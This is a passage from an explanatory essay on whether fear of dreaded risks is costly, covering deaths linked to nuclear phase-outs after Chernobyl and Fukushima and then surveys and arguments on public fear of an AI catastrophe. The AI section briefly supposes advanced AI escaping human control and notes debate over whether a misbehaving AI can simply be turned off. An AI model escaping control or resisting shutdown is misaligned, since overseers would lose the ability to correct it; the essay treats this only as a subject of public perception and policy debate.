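They then used satellite data from 2001 to 2020 to measure how air pollution changed in the nearest city when a nuclear plant opened. Haze fell by about a fifth. From this they estimated the reduction in fine particles and the resulting gain in life expectancy, which came to about 816,000 years of life per plant. They multiplied this by the number of missing reactors to get the total.

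The result is very uncertain. Given the statistical error in the first step alone, the number of missing reactors could be anywhere from about 70 to 710, and versions of the model that adjust for income or national trends roughly double the estimated slowdown. The calculation also multiplies the number of missing reactors by a benefit per plant, although many plants have several reactors. It assumes the same benefit for each missing reactor, whether it would have opened in 1987 or 2023.

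The American part of the estimate looks far too high. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 National Research Council study, which found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. Makarin and colleagues attribute 141 million lost years of life to 173 missing American plants, or about 3.7 million a year. If each person killed by pollution loses ten years of life, that is 370,000 deaths a year, at least twenty times what the Council's finding implies for that many reactors. Still, even 1 percent of the worldwide estimate would be more than three million lost years of life.

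The slowdown may not have come from fear alone. Makarin and colleagues stress lobbying by the fossil-fuel industry. In the United States, fossil-fuel companies' campaign donations rose by about 40 percent relative to other companies' in the 1986 election cycle, though this estimate is only marginally significant. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of Congress cast fewer pro-nuclear votes when they received more of this money. Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more speeches against nuclear power after the accident, but did not talk significantly more about health or clean air.

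These patterns don't show how much of the slowdown came from fear and how much from lobbying. Makarin and colleagues suggest that public fear made lobbying more effective. An earlier version of their paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), found that the slowdown in democracies was greater where fossil-fuel reserves were large, which fits this account.

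Building costs also played a part. Regulators often changed the requirements during construction, which caused delays and cost overruns. In 2017, two South Carolina utilities abandoned two unfinished reactors, and the expected cost of two others in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. Fear probably contributed to some of these requirements, but some also made reactors safer.

Comparing the years before and after 1986 cannot separate these causes, or distinguish Chernobyl's effect from that of other changes around then, such as the collapse in oil prices that year. According to Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011), Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser blame the long American halt in nuclear construction on the reaction to Three Mile Island instead. American reactors take many years to approve and build, so a decision made well before Chernobyl may explain why a plant did not open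 in the late 1980s.

Makarin and colleagues do not subtract the harm that meltdowns at the missing reactors might have caused, because meltdowns are too rare to estimate it reliably. They found that democracies kept old reactors running longer after Chernobyl, and that the average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to other countries. Older reactors have more safety incidents, so fear of accidents may have made the remaining reactors more dangerous. But the alarm also led countries to strengthen their safety rules and install faster shutdown systems (GZERO Media, 2026).

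### After Fukushima: Japan

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within 14 months, Japan had stopped producing nuclear power. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity became more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines whether people died because they heated their homes less.

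Economists studied Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014. Electricity prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region but by only 15 percent in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power. Because the government regulated prices, the economists could treat these increases as independent of household demand. People cut their electricity use within a month or two, especially in winter, and very cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more. The economists estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014.

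| Cause of death | Number of deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Cold weather after price rises, in 21 cities | At least 1,280 |
| Evacuation around Fukushima | 1,232 |
| Radiation, projected over time | 130 |

The evacuation figure comes from a newspaper's interviews with local authorities. Neidell and colleagues counted those deaths as part of the accident's toll and concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident. But in the 21 cities they studied, the shutdown killed slightly fewer, 1,280 compared with 1,362. Their conclusion depends on extending the estimate to the other 72 percent of the population, which gives about 4,600 deaths nationwide if people elsewhere were affected equally.

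The response also caused the evacuation deaths, at least in part. If they count as side effects, the response killed about 19 times as many people as the radiation is projected to kill, even without any deaths outside the 21 cities. Some people may still have been right to leave, because radiation would have harmed more people if everyone had stayed.

The abstract of the published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), still reports more deaths in very cold weather but omits the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident.

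Fear was not the only reason for the higher prices. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel in 2012, partly because of unrest in the Middle East. It was reasonable to stop reactors for inspection after a tsunami destroyed one plant, though that is a weaker justification for keeping nearly all of them closed for years. The estimate leaves out the accidents that the shutdown may have prevented and the deaths from burning more fossil fuel. Help with heating bills might have saved many of the people who died, even with every reactor closed.

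Japan has since returned to nuclear power. It restarted a reactor under new safety rules for the first time in August 2015, and its 2025 energy plan dropped the aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. In January 2026, the company that owns Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor at another plant, its first restart since the accident.

### After Fukushima: Germany

Fear had a more direct role in Germany, where the accident had not physically affected any reactors. About 250,000 people protested in the following days and weeks. The government took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline, and by May 2011 it had decided to close those eight permanently and the rest by 2022.

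In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what the first ten closures cost up to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about power plants, demand, weather and fuel prices. The model predicted each plant's electricity output with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

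In a January 2020 draft, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha put the cost of Germany's nuclear phaseout at about $12 billion a year. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, $8.7 billion of this came from air pollution and the deaths it caused, which implies a value of about $8 million per death. The published version (2022) gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, all below the draft estimate, which was worth over €10 billion. Deaths from air pollution are still the largest part of the cost.

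Unlike the Chernobyl and Japanese estimates, this one was compared with the harm from accidents that the closures might prevent. In the draft, Jarvis and colleagues found that even the largest estimates of the savings from avoided accidents and nuclear waste were far below $12 billion a year. In the published version, they concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. This is the best evidence that a retreat from nuclear power did more harm than good.

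Fukushima may not have caused all of that harm. After decades of protest, Germany had agreed around 2000 to close every reactor by 2022, and a later government extended the deadline shortly before the accident. Germany returned to the earlier policy after the accident, so some of the harm would have occurred anyway. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out, which suggests a lasting preference more than a brief panic.

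German coal plants also produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while the country's renewable capacity more than doubled. Germany could therefore have prevented most of the deaths in the estimate by using the new renewable power to replace coal first. Gawel and Strunz argue in *Why Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power is smart economics* that replacing both coal and nuclear power with renewables makes economic sense in the long run. That may be true, but replacing nuclear power first exposed people to coal smoke for longer.

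Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) that the phase-out has caused about 24,000 premature deaths since 2011, or roughly 1,600 a year. The annual toll should fall as Germany closes its remaining coal plants.

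## Is public worry about an AI catastrophe a case of dread, and is it costly?

Some AI researchers and company leaders warn that advanced AI could escape human control and kill a large share or all of humanity. Judged by its characteristics, this fear appears to be a clear case of dread, because the imagined event is catastrophic, fatal and hard to control, and the technology is new and poorly understood. But two earlier technologies also looked frightening by the same standard, and only one met lasting public resistance.

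### Genetic engineering and nanotechnology

DNA technology was among the least understood hazards on Slovic's 1987 map. Slovic wrote that a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory, where scientists splice genes from different organisms, could have immense social consequences. No such laboratory accident happened, but the European Union still stopped approving new genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004. In a Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48 percent of people thought genetically modified food was unsafe, and 13 percent thought it was safe.

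The best-known estimate of the harm from this resistance concerns Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to contain a source of vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in approving Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over the previous decade. They assumed that the rice had been ready since the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied rice growing in the Philippines, disputed this in 2016. Breeders there still had no version that did well in test plots, so Stone and Glover saw little reason to blame activists for the delay. Opponents did later stop the crop in the Philippines, which had approved it in 2021. A court revoked the permit in 2024 after farmers' groups and Greenpeace petitioned against it.

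Dread may not have been the main emotion behind the resistance. In an American survey that Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin published in 2016, 64 percent of people opposed genetically modified food, and about seven in ten of these opponents said they would oppose it whatever the risks and benefits. Disgust at the thought of eating it set these absolute opponents apart, and the original psychometric questionnaire did not include disgust among its nine qualities.

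Nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, seemed likely to meet the same resistance. People can breathe in the particles without knowing it, and scientists were unsure of the long-term effects. Campaigners demanded a moratorium in the early 2000s, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured swarms of killer nanorobots. In a 2007 study by the Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist and colleagues, people rated 20 uses of nanotechnology, and the more dreaded uses also seemed riskier to them. But when Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 surveys in 2009, people who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the reverse by three to one, and about 44 percent were unsure.

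A scare could have started in 2006, when around a hundred Germans had trouble breathing after using a household spray called Magic Nano. Investigators found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, and the story faded.

So dread ratings helped explain which uses of nanotechnology worried people most, but they did not predict whether the public would resist the technology. In hindsight, it is easy to find reasons why people reacted differently to genetically modified food and nanotechnology. Genetically modified food reached Europe soon after mad cow disease had damaged trust in food regulators, and shoppers saw little benefit in it for themselves, while nanoparticles arrived in products such as sunscreens and tennis rackets. Nobody knew beforehand how much these circumstances would matter, and nobody knows how much similar ones will matter for AI.

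### Has anyone measured dread of AI?

The psychometric evidence on AI is thin. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, included "artificial intelligence" in a list of 1,004 risks. Their 2,360 participants each rated 20 risks on nine qualities, including dread, control and fatality, so about 47 people rated each risk. The participants finished in October 2022, just before ChatGPT launched, and they could have taken "artificial intelligence" to mean anything from a chess program to a machine that takes over the world. With so many risks on the list, the familiar two-factor model also fitted less well. Newness, for instance, was associated with dread at least as closely as with the second factor.

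Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, adapted the method to 17 tasks that AI might do, such as forecasting the weather or delivering a court judgment. They asked 923 Swiss participants how risky an error would be in each task and how much AI should be involved. People generally wanted less AI where errors seemed riskier. However, they rated medical diagnosis the riskiest task, at 72 out of 100, yet wanted slightly more AI in diagnosis than in writing novels, which they rated at 28. The questions did not cover dread or large-scale harm.

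Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, rely on earlier literature when they describe AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control. They sorted 5,255 Americans by their answers to nine questions about AI's risks and benefits, and placed 29 percent in a group they named "Extreme Alarm". But alarm about AI in general is not necessarily fear of a catastrophe. There appears to be no study in which people rate an AI catastrophe itself on the psychometric qualities, so its place on Slovic's map is a guess.

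Studies using other methods give some indirect evidence, most of it against the idea that this worry is dread. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 1,100 Germans short statements about what AI might do within ten years, drawn from a list of 71. Participants rated how likely, risky and useful each development was, and whether it was good or bad overall. Usefulness predicted the overall rating better than risk did, with standardised weights of 0.67 and −0.49. This may be partly because "useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing to many people. The developments that seemed riskiest were misuse by criminals, surveillance of private life and AI control of warfare.

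Participants' judgments of whether a development would be good or bad did not depend significantly on how likely it seemed. This isn't good evidence of probability neglect, because a disaster would be bad even if it were unlikely.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already doing. In three experiments with 10,800 American and British participants, some people read five headlines about existential risks, others read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.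 In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after reading the existential headlines, but there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

Participants also thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, even when asked to suppose that each had happened. If they had dreaded an AI catastrophe, they should have rated its impact as clearly worse. A ten-point scale may have hidden some of the difference, and the experiments took place in the first half of 2024, when AI was much less capable. Still, these answers look more like indifference to the size of the harm than like dread.

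### Do people act on the fear?

Worry about AI has become common. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of 2,140 American adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers. One man they interviewed, a truck driver in Minnesota, was most worried that self-driving trucks would take his job. People can want AI to slow down without thinking about extinction.

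Warning of extinction also seems to be a poor way to rouse people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked which was the most and which the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall, although they ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. The researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they had no obvious reason to play down its dangers. But they tested only three messages on each theme, and finding a message compelling doesn't mean someone will sign a petition or change their vote.

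Dread after September 11 led people to avoid flying, but there is little sign that people are avoiding AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 21 percent in 2023. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025) found that Americans' views of the field did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more of them started using AI.

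Rising chatbot use is weaker evidence against dread than it seems. People who give up chatbots are no safer from an AI that escapes control, so this fear, like fear of nuclear reactors, should appear mainly in politics.

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution, familiar objections to any large industrial site. Ballots don't record motives, so some voters may also have had larger fears about AI, but the campaigns did not need those fears to win.

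### The case that fear will cost too much

Public fear could still lead to costly policies, as it did with nuclear power. A death caused by a medicine arriving five years late matters as much as a death in an accident, but it attracts little attention because nobody can name the victim. Dong, Conway and colleagues write in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* that some fears about AI in particular occupations are legitimate, but others may keep people from taking up a beneficial technology.

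Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed a fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to reorganise their work before they can use it well. That would leave time to notice and correct failures. They also think drastic precautions would create dangers of their own. If governments allowed only a few companies to build advanced AI, those companies would gain a great deal of power, and a failure at one of them would affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, for example through better cyber defences and incident reporting, because these measures help whether or not a catastrophe is likely.

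AI has become far more capable since they wrote, but that does not refute their argument, which depends mostly on how quickly people adopt AI and whether people keep control of it. The argument is most vulnerable to the possibility that a system does great harm before most organisations have adopted it, perhaps while still inside the company that built it.

The restrictions they oppose are now before Congress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A law that broad would have large and immediate side effects, but Congress has not passed it. So far, the side effects of fearing an AI catastrophe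 are mostly predictions, whereas those of avoiding nuclear power have been accumulating for decades.

### The case that people fear it too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argued in a 2008 essay on biases and global risks that people prepare for the disasters they remember. They buy flood insurance after floods, for example, but no one has a memory of human extinction. Concern also fails to grow with the number of victims. In one experiment he cites, people would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. But Yudkowsky also wrote that people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. This bias could work in the other direction, by making a vivid story of AI takeover too convincing.

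In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener explained how the same public can fear some rare events too much and others too little. Terrorist attacks are rare, but most people have seen one on television. People have no image of an event that has never happened, and its death toll may be too large for them to grasp emotionally. The threat of a lawsuit also cannot deter a company from a mistake that would destroy the courts. If Wiener is right, September 11 is a misleading precedent for public fear of an AI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest a similar problem with the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which alarmed Americans about nuclear war, because its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

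Many specialists also worry about AI, whereas experts on nuclear power were generally calmer than the public. In MIT's 2026 survey of 272 experts, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the average estimates gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms, so these are not estimates of extinction. The accompanying paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cautions that the participants specialized in AI risk and had no record as forecasters, and that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

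A broader survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found much less alarm among 4,260 AI researchers questioned in mid-2024. Asked for their single biggest worry, only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named the difficulty of controlling AI or aligning it with human values. Misuse, misinformation and jobs all ranked higher, and 87 percent thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

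The two surveys can be reconciled. The median estimate in a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause extinction, which is an enormous risk by the standards of aviation. A researcher may believe that estimate and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

Experts also differ in what they have studied. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 41 percent of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors, agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI. Fifteen percent of those who knew the term agreed. Learning about the problem may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about it.

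### An event with no base rate

Both cases depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Gigerenzer could estimate the risk of flying from a long record of past flights and deaths. AI has never caused a catastrophe that killed millions of people, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that such a catastrophe has been equally likely in each of the four years since ChatGPT's launch.

| Assumed chance of catastrophe per year | Chance of four years without one |
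| --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 66 percent |
| 1 percent | 96 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 99.6 percent |

Four years without a catastrophe is the most likely result in every row. Someone who began by considering annual chances of 10 percent and 0.1 percent equally plausible should now favour the lower figure by only about 60 to 40. The evidence is weaker still because the chance has surely changed over time. The systems of 2022 could not have taken over anything, so their record is little evidence about the systems of 2030. Extinction could also never appear in the record, because nobody would be left to record it.

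The alternative is to use a base rate from similar events, but people disagree about what counts as similar. Most past predictions that a technology would end the world were wrong, which suggests a low probability, but the many less capable species that humans have driven to extinction suggest a higher one.

The difference between the two meanings of dread matters here. Psychologists could soon test whether an AI catastrophe fits Slovic's pattern of ratings. But Gigerenzer's dread risks are unlikely by definition, so anyone who calls an AI catastrophe a dread risk in his sense, and concludes that the fear is excessive, has assumed that the catastrophe is unlikely, which is the point in dispute. Those who say the public fears AI too little make the opposite assumption.

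Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject. But if the estimates are that unreliable, nobody can use them to show that the danger is small either. The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof, which Narayanan and Kapoor place on those who want to restrict AI and supporters of a ban place on the companies that build it.
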